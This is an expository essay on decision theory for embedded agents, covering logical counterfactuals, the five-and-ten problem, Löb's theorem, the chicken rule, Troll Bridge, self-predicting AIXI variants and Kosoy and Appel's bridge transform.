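Abram Demski tried to do without a logical prior in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). His agent faces the mugging at one digit of pi after another and adopts the strategy with the best average payoff so far. About half the digits are odd, so paying does better on average, even though the agent can compute every digit. But if the sequence contains only positions with even digits, refusing does better. The agent may face the same request in both sequences, so its answer depends on the choice of sequence, much as it would depend on the choice of prior.

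In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski instead lets an early stage of a logical inductor choose the policy, relying on that stage not having learned the digit yet. But a commenter on the post argues that a very early stage makes silly choices because it has learned too little about other things too, while a later one has already learned facts that the agent needed to ignore. Adjusting how long to wait can improve the balance but can't remove the trade-off.

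Demski and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025, pointing out that a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, so an agent bound by them would be following arbitrary judgements. They want an agent that acts as though it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, which Omega tosses a few times for practice in front of the agent before the real toss. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads.

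If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. The agent chooses its policy from the prior in both versions, but the best policy uses the evidence only in the first. The same distinction applies to Nesov's answer sheets. If an order affects only sheets for formulas with the same parity as Q, a policy of ordering the answer one has proved is right almost every time, even when judged in advance.

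To apply this to mathematics, an agent needs an equivalent of the practice tosses. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's whole list of beliefs at a given time. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence that states all those probabilities is longer than any of those sentences. The inductor therefore assigns no probability to what its next beliefs will be. Sam Eisenstat devised a modified version, Bayesian Logical Induction, that puts extra constraints on beliefs about such long sentences, so that each change in the probabilities counts as conditioning on an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more constraints would let an updateless agent reason sensibly about its own policies.

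Even a successful construction would leave open which mathematical truths the prior should include. Benson-Tilsen allows it to include some, since an agent that has always known a digit never has to change its weights. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski lists which truths to include among the main philosophical questions for updateless theories. He also suggests, in a proposal he describes as unfinished, that an agent may reasonably refuse the original mugging if it cares only about the world in which the coin landed as it did. The same would presumably apply to an agent that has computed the digit and cares only about worlds with the actual digits of pi.

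## When the mathematical fact is the agent's own action

A digit of pi stays the same whatever anybody believes about it, but an agent's beliefs can affect mathematical facts about its own actions. If the agent's program is deterministic, "My program outputs *left*" is a mathematical proposition. The agent can form a belief about it while the program is still running and use that belief to decide what to do, so the belief helps to produce the fact it is about. Some beliefs of this kind make themselves true, but a robot that always turns the opposite way from its prediction can never predict its turn correctly.

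### An agent that acts on proofs

A simple design for studying such beliefs comes from Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, who worked it out with Vladimir Nesov. Write A() for the output of the agent's program and U() for the payoff that the universe's program returns. The universe's program contains the agent's, perhaps in several places, and the agent has the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a proof of

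A() = a → U() = u

for some payoff u. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, and an imaginary device called an oracle tells the agent at once whether a statement has a proof.

In Newcomb's problem, the universe's program runs the agent's program A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to carry out the choice. Anyone can prove from the universe's program that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. The choice and the prediction both depend on A in the code, so the agent doesn't need a logical node to connect them.

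However, "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. For an agent that will take one box, the statement "if A() takes both boxes, Santa Claus appears" is true, and a strong enough formal system can prove it. Slepnev calls such conditionals silly, but admits that nobody can say exactly how they differ from serious ones.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant use a very easy choice to illustrate the damage that silly conditionals can do. An agent may take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and the universe pays whatever the note is worth. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

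(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

We would expect it to take the ten. The reason it doesn't is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P itself:

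□(□P → P) → □P.

Peano arithmetic therefore can't vouch in advance for proofs of a statement unless it can already prove that statement. Now let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
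4. The agent does not take the ten, so "A() = 10" is false. The second half of P is then true as well, whatever follows the arrow.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking the ten pays nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the ten. The logic contains no error that further thought could correct. More time to think makes the outcome worse, since a hurried agent might not find the proof and would then take the ten by default.

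Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent is slightly rigged, because only proofs in favour of the five can change its behaviour. An agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds would take the ten, since it is easy to prove what each note pays. But if we rewrite the universe's program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to follow, those proofs get longer while the spurious proof barely does, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

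Using probabilities in place of proofs leads to a similar difficulty. The expected payoff of taking the ten depends on probabilities of the form P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A), where A is the statement that the agent takes the ten. If the agent is certain that it won't, the ratio is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

People don't seem to have this problem. If you ask someone who knows they will take the ten to imagine taking the five, they may say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm, because it counts against the worse option. The formal agent has an equally absurd belief about the better option, so it takes the five.

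### Acting against a proof of one's own action

Slepnev's agent avoids the trap by first applying a rule due to Nesov. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action immediately. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the agent does not take the ten. The agent's rule would then make it take the ten, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof. There is also no proof that taking the ten pays nothing. The universe's code already yields a proof that taking the ten pays $10, and the two conditionals together would imply that the agent does not take the ten, which would trigger the rule. Only the real payoffs can be proved, so the agent takes the ten.

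We can work this out from outside arithmetic by assuming that arithmetic is sound. Arithmetic can't prove that the agent takes the ten, because it would then also prove that the agent does not take the five, and the rule would make the agent take the five. The agent behaves sensibly, but it can never prove in its own formal system what it is going to do.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows how the order in which an agent searches for proofs can lead it to act on a spurious one. The agent goes through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and begins by trying to prove that taking the five pays $5 and that taking the ten pays $0. If arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the ten, the agent will find proofs of both payoffs, and so will not take the ten.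 Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five.

Now suppose the agent begins, for each note, by trying to prove the highest possible payoff, $10. A proof that it does not take the ten would make it assign a payoff of $10 to the ten. If it breaks ties in favour of the ten, it would then take the ten, so a sound system contains no such proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that for agents of this type, starting from the highest payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever the real payoffs are. Like Nesov's rule, this order works because a proof that the agent avoids an action would push it towards that action.

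He doesn't find this result attractive. An agent that plays chicken sabotages its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to carry over to probabilities. An agent that takes any action it assigns probability zero may just assign every action a positive probability too small to be useful.

### Uncertainty and exploration

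A real agent is never quite sure what it will do, since its hardware may be faulty even if it knows its program perfectly. The probabilities it assigns conditional on each action are therefore defined, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that they needn't be sensible. For example, a robot that nearly always takes the left path could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but a damaged robot would probably also do something disastrous. The robot therefore expects a disaster if it goes right, so it goes left and may never find out that the right path is better.

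Taking each action at random now and then is more effective than merely being unsure which action one will take. An agent that plays the five-and-ten game many times and occasionally takes the ten will see that doing so pays $10. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to act at random, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. The rule "if you are too sure what you will do, do something else" has this effect, and is a probabilistic analogue of playing chicken.

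Exploration can be harmful, and agents sometimes learn the wrong lesson from it. Garrabrant points out in the comments on *Decision theory*, his 2018 post with Demski (not Salamon's post of the same title), that an agent that tries everything will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. An action taken unpredictably can also have a different result from the same action taken routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but a candidate who concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes a habit of it won't get the job.

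Garrabrant gives an example in which ignoring proofs about its own action doesn't help the agent. Twins with the same code each face the five-and-ten choice, and a checker pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. An agent that ignores proofs about itself can still prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the five, and infer that taking the ten would pay nothing. The commenter he was answering objected that if each twin kept a tiny chance of doing otherwise, neither could prove exactly what the other would do. That seems to work here, but it requires both agents to be random in a way that the rest of the world ignores, and Garrabrant thinks this amounts to giving the agent a ready-made separation from its environment.

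### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, discovered by Sam Eisenstat, that defeats agents which play chicken. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the first version means that the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying on this side is worth 0. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Its reasoning, which Peano arithmetic can reproduce, is this:

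1. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10, and suppose that the agent nevertheless crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Crossing can't have two different payoffs, so arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross. But arithmetic can also check the proof that led the agent to cross, and so proves that it does. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
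4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing pays −10.

The agent doesn't cross. Demski objects to the belief behind this decision. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that needs proof can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

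In the second version the decision is wrong too. The agent now assigns probabilities, and gives zero to anything it can refute. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, which is the chicken rule again. If it gives staying a probability of zero, it stays. Otherwise it maximises expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

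Suppose again that it is provable that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. Its expected payoff would be −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and it stays. The argument still works if being blown up loses the agent only a millionth of a point. A cautious gambler would accept that risk for a gain of 10, but this agent stays because it is certain that crossing would bring the worst outcome.

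Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts crossing at random as crossing for a bad reason. Demski reports that a logical inductor that explores might cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 points each time, and then find the proof and stop. A simple trial-and-error learner that never reasons about itself can do better. If it starts out optimistic enough, it keeps crossing forever, with occasional explosions when it explores.

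Several readers thought the agent's reasoning was fine. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but decides against it because only bad players give up their queen, and a bad player would bungle the next four moves. He later granted that a move that already looks foolish can be evidence that the player will make more mistakes, but he still rejected this reasoning when the move looks foolish only because of those expected mistakes. He also granted that the agent that needs proofs might not be reasoning this way, but thought that the agent that uses probabilities was, because it has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish.

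Another commenter suggested that somebody who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has gone wrong and expect an explosion, but that the agent should leave this inference out when it decides. Demski agreed, and said this was the problem he meant to point out. The agent makes the same mistake as the person who won't pet the cat, except that it treats its action as evidence about its own soundness instead of about the parasite. Nobody has a general rule for which inferences the agent should leave out. The chicken rule protects the agent from spurious proofs but also stops it from crossing the bridge.

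### Taylor's two alternatives

One response is to look for a better theory of counterlogicals. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues that embedded agents need one, and tries to build it first with causal graphs and then with proof search. Jessica Taylor thinks looking for such a theory is misguided. She points out that no good account exists, and gives a reason to doubt that one could, which is that anyone who reasons for long enough about a world where a program returns something other than what it really returns will reach a contradiction.

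She still has to explain how the robot that learns its source code is A and takes action X can later remember having been able to take Y. Her first explanation, **counterfactual nonrealism**, says that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, only facts about what it did and saw. Before it acted, it had options only in the sense that it was uncertain which action it would take. It could choose by comparing conditionals such as "A() = a → U() = u" while it was still ignorant enough for them to be informative.

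The drawback, as Taylor says, is that the conditionals stop being useful once the robot has worked out that it takes X, because every conditional about taking Y is then trivially true. Two observers who have done different amounts of thinking will judge the same choice by different conditionals, so it is hard for one agent to say whether another chose well. Spurious proofs are also a danger.

Demski has some sympathy with nonrealism but objects to Taylor's use of the implication arrow to express it. He would have the agent use conditional probabilities instead, and treat them as basic rather than define them as a ratio. The agent would then have a belief about what follows from crossing the bridge even where the ratio is 0/0, and it would not have to let the troll argument settle that belief. Taylor agrees that Troll Bridge is a problem for nonrealists, who probably need the chicken rule.

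Her second explanation, which she prefers, is **policy-dependent source code**. A program can implement only one policy (one mapping from observations to actions). So if the robot had taken Y after seeing that its code was A, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, say B. But then it would not have seen that its code was A. On this view, the world in which the robot takes Y contains no contradiction, and the puzzle arose because we changed the robot's action without changing its program.

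In that world the robot's programmers wrote B, so something earlier was also different, whether what they wanted, some random event, or the starting conditions of the universe. Taylor accepts this and gives up the assumption that what an agent has observed by a certain time depends only on what it did before then. The agent then no longer needs to play chicken, because a proof that code A takes the five doesn't show what happens if the agent takes the ten, since an agent that takes the ten doesn't have code A.

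However, it is unclear which program the robot would have had. A reader pointed out that many programs take Y in this situation, and Taylor conceded that her theory doesn't select one. Another reader suggested the smallest change, a program just like A except that it returns Y here. Taylor saw this as one way to fill in the theory, but noted that a troll could punish an agent that evaluates its options by inserting special cases into its own code.

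Demski's main objection concerns learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always yields 10, and right, which yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world containing such an agent may be very different from the real one, and going right there might yield 100. Demski objects that this would not be a reason to go right in the real world.

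Taylor replied that believers in logical counterfactuals have to suppose something stranger, namely that a program which maximises its payoff, and has learned that left is better, goes right. She finds it much easier to suppose that an agent which goes right is not a pure optimiser. If you form a policy of going right on the hundredth turn, she says, you should expect to discover that your code isn't that of a pure optimiser.

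Demski thought this missed the point, and made his worry more specific. Imagine a series of exceptional agents, in which the Nth goes right if it has played at least N turns and has gone right on no more than one turn in N. Suppose that rewards vary wildly between the worlds that produce these agents, and that a tenth of those worlds are far better than the real one. By about the tenth agent in the series, we should expect to find one that lives in a far better world. The real agent copies that agent's policy, because acting differently would prove that it isn't that agent. It must then go right whenever it has gone right on no more than a tenth of its turns, so it never learns to go left more than about 90 per cent of the time. Demski admits that the argument is loose, since Taylor has not specified a full decision procedure.

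In her answer, Taylor distinguished two things that people call an agent's utility function. One is the agent's working idea of what it wants, which it uses when deliberating. The other is the function, if any, that its finished policy maximises. If an agent's working idea favours left and it considers going right on the tenth turn, it can make sense of that in three ways: going right maximises the working idea after all, its policy maximises something else, or its policy doesn't maximise anything. Logical counterfactuals require the first, which she considers the weirdest.

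This is a good reason to prefer Taylor's imagined worlds to contradictory ones, but it doesn't solve the problem of the exceptional agents, who are all in worlds of the second or third kind. Taylor herself says that an odd decision would be evidence that an odd process produced it, and she expects her theory to have much in common with evidential decision theory, which treats acts as evidence. Demski found the approach more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail on the problem he had described.

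### Whether the belief explains the action

We usually explain what people do by what they want and believe. The five-and-ten agent seems to fit this pattern, since it wants money, believes the ten would bring it none, and takes the five. If we only ask what caused the agent's choice, this explanation is correct. The proof physically caused the choice, and a version of the agent that hadn't found the proof would have taken the ten.

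Ramsey and Stalnaker relied on a link between true beliefs and success, which fails for the five-and-ten agent. All of its beliefs are true, and it loses $5 by acting on them. Possible-worlds propositions can't pick out the belief responsible, because "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true in every world and so counts as something everybody believes, including people who find the agent's choice absurd. The explanation has to mention the sentence the agent proved and how its program responds to such proofs.

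Nesov stresses that a designer can choose this response. A commenter on the 2018 post had suggested that an agent which examines its own algorithm, and finds that it takes the ten, can stop there. Nesov asked what happens if it finds that it takes the five. An agent doesn't have to do what it has predicted, because its designer can choose any rule for converting predictions into decisions. If the rule is to do the opposite, the agent can't have a correct prediction before it decides. A belief about one's own action can therefore be an input to the decision, like any other belief, but the agent can't always have a true one in time. The commenter was unconvinced and held that an agent whose analysis of its algorithm disagrees with what the algorithm does just needs a better analyser. That would be right if an outside observer did the analysis, but when the analysis is a step in the algorithm,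 improving it can change what the algorithm does.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI is Hutter's model of an ideal agent that stands outside its environment. Recent work on it examines agents that learn to predict their own actions from experience instead of proving what they will do. Self-AIXI, a version from 2023, has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is running. At each step, it takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as it expects to. It learns from its own choices, so it comes to expect more like them. Under certain assumptions, it ends up acting as AIXI would, although it never plans more than one step ahead.

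Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, which uses a single model for both its actions and its percepts (its observations and rewards). The model is a weighted mixture of hypotheses that each predict the whole history, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicted the agent's last action well. The agent's own behaviour therefore counts as evidence about its environment.

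Predicting its own actions can interfere with an agent's learning. In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never settles on this rule, though a person would notice it almost at once. Standard AIXI, which doesn't predict its own actions, learns the rule whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI can fail because it is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so none of them describes the process that produces its actions.

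The result covers the worst case. The troublesome sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Some of the hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so the model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 partly fixes the problem, because the model then learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for stochastic environments.

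Another remedy is to make the agent one of its own hypotheses. Reflective oracles, an invention of Benja Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano, answer questions about the outputs of machines that can consult the same oracle. An AIXI-like agent that uses one can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on this work and also offer an alternative to the oracle. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. From these beliefs they derive two predictors:

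- a self-model, ρ(a | h), the probability of taking action a after history h;
- an environment model, ρ(e | h, a), the probability of percept e after history h and action a.

To choose, the agent replaces the self-model with a candidate policy π and leaves the environment model unchanged. It then adopts the policy with the highest expected reward. An agent that thinks another agent resembles it will treat its own action as evidence about the other's action, so two copies can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without reading each other's code.

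The environment model is undefined for any action that the self-model gives probability zero, which is the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every history and every action must have some positive probability. They note that including one universe where everything happens at random is enough.

This defines the probabilities, but they can still be absurd in the way Demski and Garrabrant warned about. Suppose an agent assigns 99 per cent probability to a universe where it always takes the $5 note and each note pays its face value. It assigns the other 1 per cent to a universe where it picks a note at random and, whichever it picks, receives nothing half the time, $5 a quarter of the time and $10 a quarter of the time.

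| Action considered | Weight on the first universe | Weight on the random universe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the five | 99.5% | 0.5% | $4.99 |
| Take the ten | 0 | 100% | $3.75 |

The agent is almost certain that it lives in the first universe, where a ten-dollar note is worth $10. But in that universe it never takes the ten, so when it considers taking the ten, it assigns all probability to the other universe. It takes the five, receives $5, and becomes even more certain that it lives in the first universe.

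Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. The theorem concerns predictions along the actual history, and the agent in the table makes these very well. They also describe a causal version of the agent, which updates its beliefs on percepts but not on its own actions. It would still give the first universe 99 per cent probability and would value the ten at about $9.94, provided that universe specifies what an untaken note would have paid. They prefer the evidential version because it allows cooperation between similar agents and matches the conditional probabilities that current AI prediction models estimate.

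Both versions predict the agent as part of the world, but at the moment of choice they set that prediction aside and treat the agent's policy as a variable. Demski and Garrabrant observe that once we can try different agents in the same problem, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. Meulemans and colleagues can substitute policies because every history in their framework has its actions and percepts labelled. An agent with only a physical description of the world would first have to find out which events were outputs of its own program.

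## A joint model of computations and physics

An agent that has only a physical description of its world must work out which events are outputs of its own program. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) proposes a method that starts with the agent's joint beliefs about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. An operation called the bridge transform uses these beliefs to derive which programs the world runs, and the agent finds itself by checking whether its own program is among them.

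### The cost of starting from one's own senses

AIXI's hypotheses predict its observations, such as the images from its camera, but the laws of physics alone don't specify what those will be. A hypothesis that describes physics also needs bridge rules, which specify where in the universe the camera is, how its state becomes an image, and how the agent's outputs move its motors. These rules make the hypothesis longer, and AIXI gives longer hypotheses less weight. Kosoy and Appel suspect that the bridge rules take more bits to write down than the laws of physics do.

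Kosoy and Appel argue that a few thousand extra bits can matter to practical learners. An ideal learner makes up for the extra bits after a similar number of mistakes, but a practical learner can make far more. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right n-digit password needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with n.

Starting from the senses also makes some odd hypotheses look simple. "If every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a theory about pixels, but a very long one to a theory about particles, because a camera is a complicated arrangement of particles. Throwing a towel over the camera could therefore make AIXI unsure about physics, which it shouldn't. Such an agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour the theory of evolution for explaining why it exists.

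A physicalist agent, in Kosoy and Appel's sense, has hypotheses that describe the whole world without giving any camera's view a special place. It knows its own source code, and it is present wherever the world runs that code.

### Uncertainty without odds

Before it has computed the digit, Kosoy and Appel's agent can decline to give odds on "even" instead of assigning it a probability of 50 per cent. It represents its Knightian uncertainty as an unweighted set of probability distributions, which may include every distribution from "certainly even" to "certainly odd". The agent finds each option's highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then picks the option for which that loss is smallest. An agent with no view about the digit would accept a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even only if the ticket were free, and would sell one only for the full dollar.

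This is extremely cautious, but it comes with a guarantee. In an interview on episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022), Vanessa Kosoy explains that if the true environment lies anywhere in the agent's set, the agent gets at least the expected utility it counted on. Ordinary Bayesian agents have few such guarantees unless their prior gives the truth some weight, which is hard for an embedded agent because it is smaller than its world. A set of distributions can contain the truth without describing it fully. For example, an agent might predict every second bit of a data stream and leave the others completely open.

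### Tables of results and physical states

The agent's hypotheses concern two sets:

- **Γ** is the set of possible results of all the programs under consideration. If R is the set of programs and Σ the set of possible outputs, then Γ = Σᴿ. Each element y of Γ is a complete table that lists an output y(r) for every program r.
- **Φ** is the set of possible physical states. It can differ from one hypothesis to another, so one may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of furniture.

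Kosoy and Appel assume for simplicity that both sets are finite. Each table in Γ is just a list, like the plausible worlds in logical induction. Only one table is correct, and the rest contain falsehoods such as 7 × 9 = 16.

A *contribution* is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than 1. A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions on Γ × Φ, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of a table and a physical state. At least one contribution in the set must add up to 1. The set must also be closed, contain every mixture of its members, and contain any contribution that we can get by lowering a member's weights. If f is a loss, its worst-case expected value is

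Θ(f) = the maximum, over all θ in Θ, of the sum of θ(y, x) f(y, x).

The pairs let an agent connect mathematics and physics while remaining ignorant of both. For example, an agent can be sure that the parity machine turns left if the digit is even and right if it is odd, without having a view about the digit or the turn.

### The two conditions of the bridge transform

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, the set α of all tables compatible with the physical facts. The world runs a program when all the tables in α give the same output for it.

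Marcus Ogren gives an example in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). Suppose some tables in α give 7 × 9 as 16 and others give it as 42. Then nothing in the physical world can depend on the product, so nobody has typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. This notion of running a program is broad, since it includes the grid, even though rows of objects don't carry out a procedure. The world can also run a program partly. If a robot's turn reveals only whether a digit is even, all the tables in α agree on the digit's parity but not on which digit it is.

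Formally, the bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions on triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ belongs to it if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. θ(y, α, x) is above zero only if y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) is the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

Under the first condition, the correct table must be one that the physical facts leave open. To apply the second, we replace each table with any other, keeping α and the physical state fixed. We delete the weight wherever the new table isn't in α, and then drop α. The result must already be in the agent's hypothesis. This means that if the physical facts leave a table open, the hypothesis must allow that table to occur together with those facts.

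Kosoy and Appel interpret the definition as letting mathematics vary freely as long as the facts fixed by physics stay the same. However, they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, rather than by arguing that it captures what running a program means.

### The parity machine under the transform

For the parity machine, let Γ = {even, odd} and Φ = {left, right}. The set α can be {even}, {odd} or {even, odd}. The world runs the parity program in the first two cases but not in the third. There are four possible functions s: keep both answers, swap them, change both to "even", or change both to "odd".

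Suppose the agent is sure that the machine never fails, so the turn follows the digit, but is uncertain about the digit. Θ then contains every contribution that puts weight only on (even, left) and (odd, right). This belief implies that the world must run the program. If the world could leave it unrun, some contribution in the transform would put weight on an element such as (even, {even, odd}, left). If we change both answers to "odd", the weight survives because "odd" is in α, and it moves to (odd, left), where Θ allows none. The same argument with "even" excludes (odd, {even, odd}, right). Weight on (even, {even}, left) causes no such conflict, because changing the answer to "odd" takes the answer outside α, and we delete the weight.

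**The robot always turns left.** The agent still leaves open whether the digit is even or odd, but Θ now allows weight on (even, left) and (odd, left). Suppose all the weight is on (even, {even, odd}, left). However we change the answer, the weight lands on one of the two permitted pairs, so the world need not run the program. The world might still run it, because putting all the weight on (even, {even}, left) also meets both conditions.

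An agent can meaningfully ask whether the world runs a program only while it is uncertain of the result. Suppose the agent is certain that the digit is even and that the robot turns left, so Θ allows weight only on (even, left). The transform can't put weight on (even, {even, odd}, left), because changing the answer to "odd" would move that weight to (odd, left), which Θ forbids. The transform therefore implies that the world runs the program, even if this robot is the toy car with locked wheels. Kosoy notes that the answer is always yes if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2.

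Kosoy and Appel need Knightian uncertainty about mathematics because exact odds on the digit, such as a price of 50 cents for "the digit is even", are not enough. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of exactly 50 per cent to (even, left) and (odd, left), and take any contribution in the transform whose weights add up to 1. Half its weight is on "even" and half on "odd". If any of the "even" weight had α = {even, odd}, changing both answers to "odd" would raise the weight on "odd" above one half, which Θ doesn't allow. So none of the "even" weight has this α, and by the same argument none of the "odd" weight does either. Only a contribution whose weights add up to less than 1 can give any weight to α = {even, odd}, that is, to the program's not being run.

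**The robot errs on 1 per cent of runs.** The agent leaves the digit open, but expects a left turn with probability 0.99 if it is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Consider the weight that falls on a left turn with α = {even, odd}. Changing both answers to "odd" moves all of it to (odd, left), where Θ allows at most 0.01. Changing both to "even" shows in the same way that the weight on a right turn with α = {even, odd} is at most 0.01. So at most 0.02 of the probability can fall on the world's not running the program. This contribution reaches the limit:

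| Digit | α | Turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | {even} | left | 0.98 |
| even | {even, odd} | left | 0.01 |
| even | {even, odd} | right | 0.01 |

If we leave the answers unchanged, the weights are 0.99 for (even, left) and 0.01 for (even, right), as Θ requires when the digit is even. If we change the answers to "odd", the first row disappears and the other rows give 0.01 to (odd, left) and 0.01 to (odd, right), which is within the limits for an odd digit. Swapping the answers has the same effect, and changing both to "even" changes nothing.

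The figure is twice the error rate because a robot that ignored the digit on 2 per cent of runs, and tossed a fair coin instead, would turn the wrong way on 1 per cent of all runs. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a program with two possible outputs, the greatest probability that the world doesn't run it is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here (0.98 + 0.98)/2 = 0.98. The greatest probability would also be 0.02 for a robot that turned the wrong way 99 times in 100, and it would be 1 for a robot that was wrong half the time.

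### Which machines count

The result for the faulty robot depends on how much detail Φ includes about it. The parity machine's faults reverse the turn, so a faulty run still depends on the digit. If Φ also records whether a fault occurred, a left turn without a fault is possible only if the digit is even, and a left turn with a fault only if it is odd. Every physical state then rules out one answer, and the limit falls from 0.02 to zero. Kosoy and Appel prove that a more detailed description can reveal more computation but can't rule out a program that the coarser description implied the world runs.

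The transform gives a partial answer to the triviality arguments about stones and walls. An agent that doesn't know the digit, and expects a stone to warm up the same way whatever the digit is, has no reason to conclude that a world containing only the stone runs the parity program. Mapping the stone's temperatures to the steps of the calculation doesn't change this, because the temperatures don't rule out either answer. But once the agent has computed the digit, the transform implies that the world with the stone runs the program, so triviality returns in the case Copeland complained about, where somebody has already finished the computation.

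Kosoy and Appel consider a related worry, that whether the world runs a program depends on what an agent knows. They reply that an agent is part of the physical world. When it learns a fact, its memory records the fact, so the fact shows up in physics, and another agent that knows this should agree. They present this reply as a possibility to develop, not a proof. It works well for the universe as a whole, because once somebody has worked out the digit, the universe contains the result. It doesn't help decide whether the toy car ran the program, because the digit is recorded in someone else's memory.

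The gate that computes AND under one labelling and OR under another causes no difficulty. If the physical facts settle the output of AND for a given pair of inputs, they also settle the output of OR for the inverted inputs, because each result determines the other. The world therefore runs both programs, and the same is true of MacAskill's two calculators, whichever sign they show. No labelling has to be chosen, but only because running a program here means settling its result, by whatever procedure.

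### How the agent finds itself and compares policies

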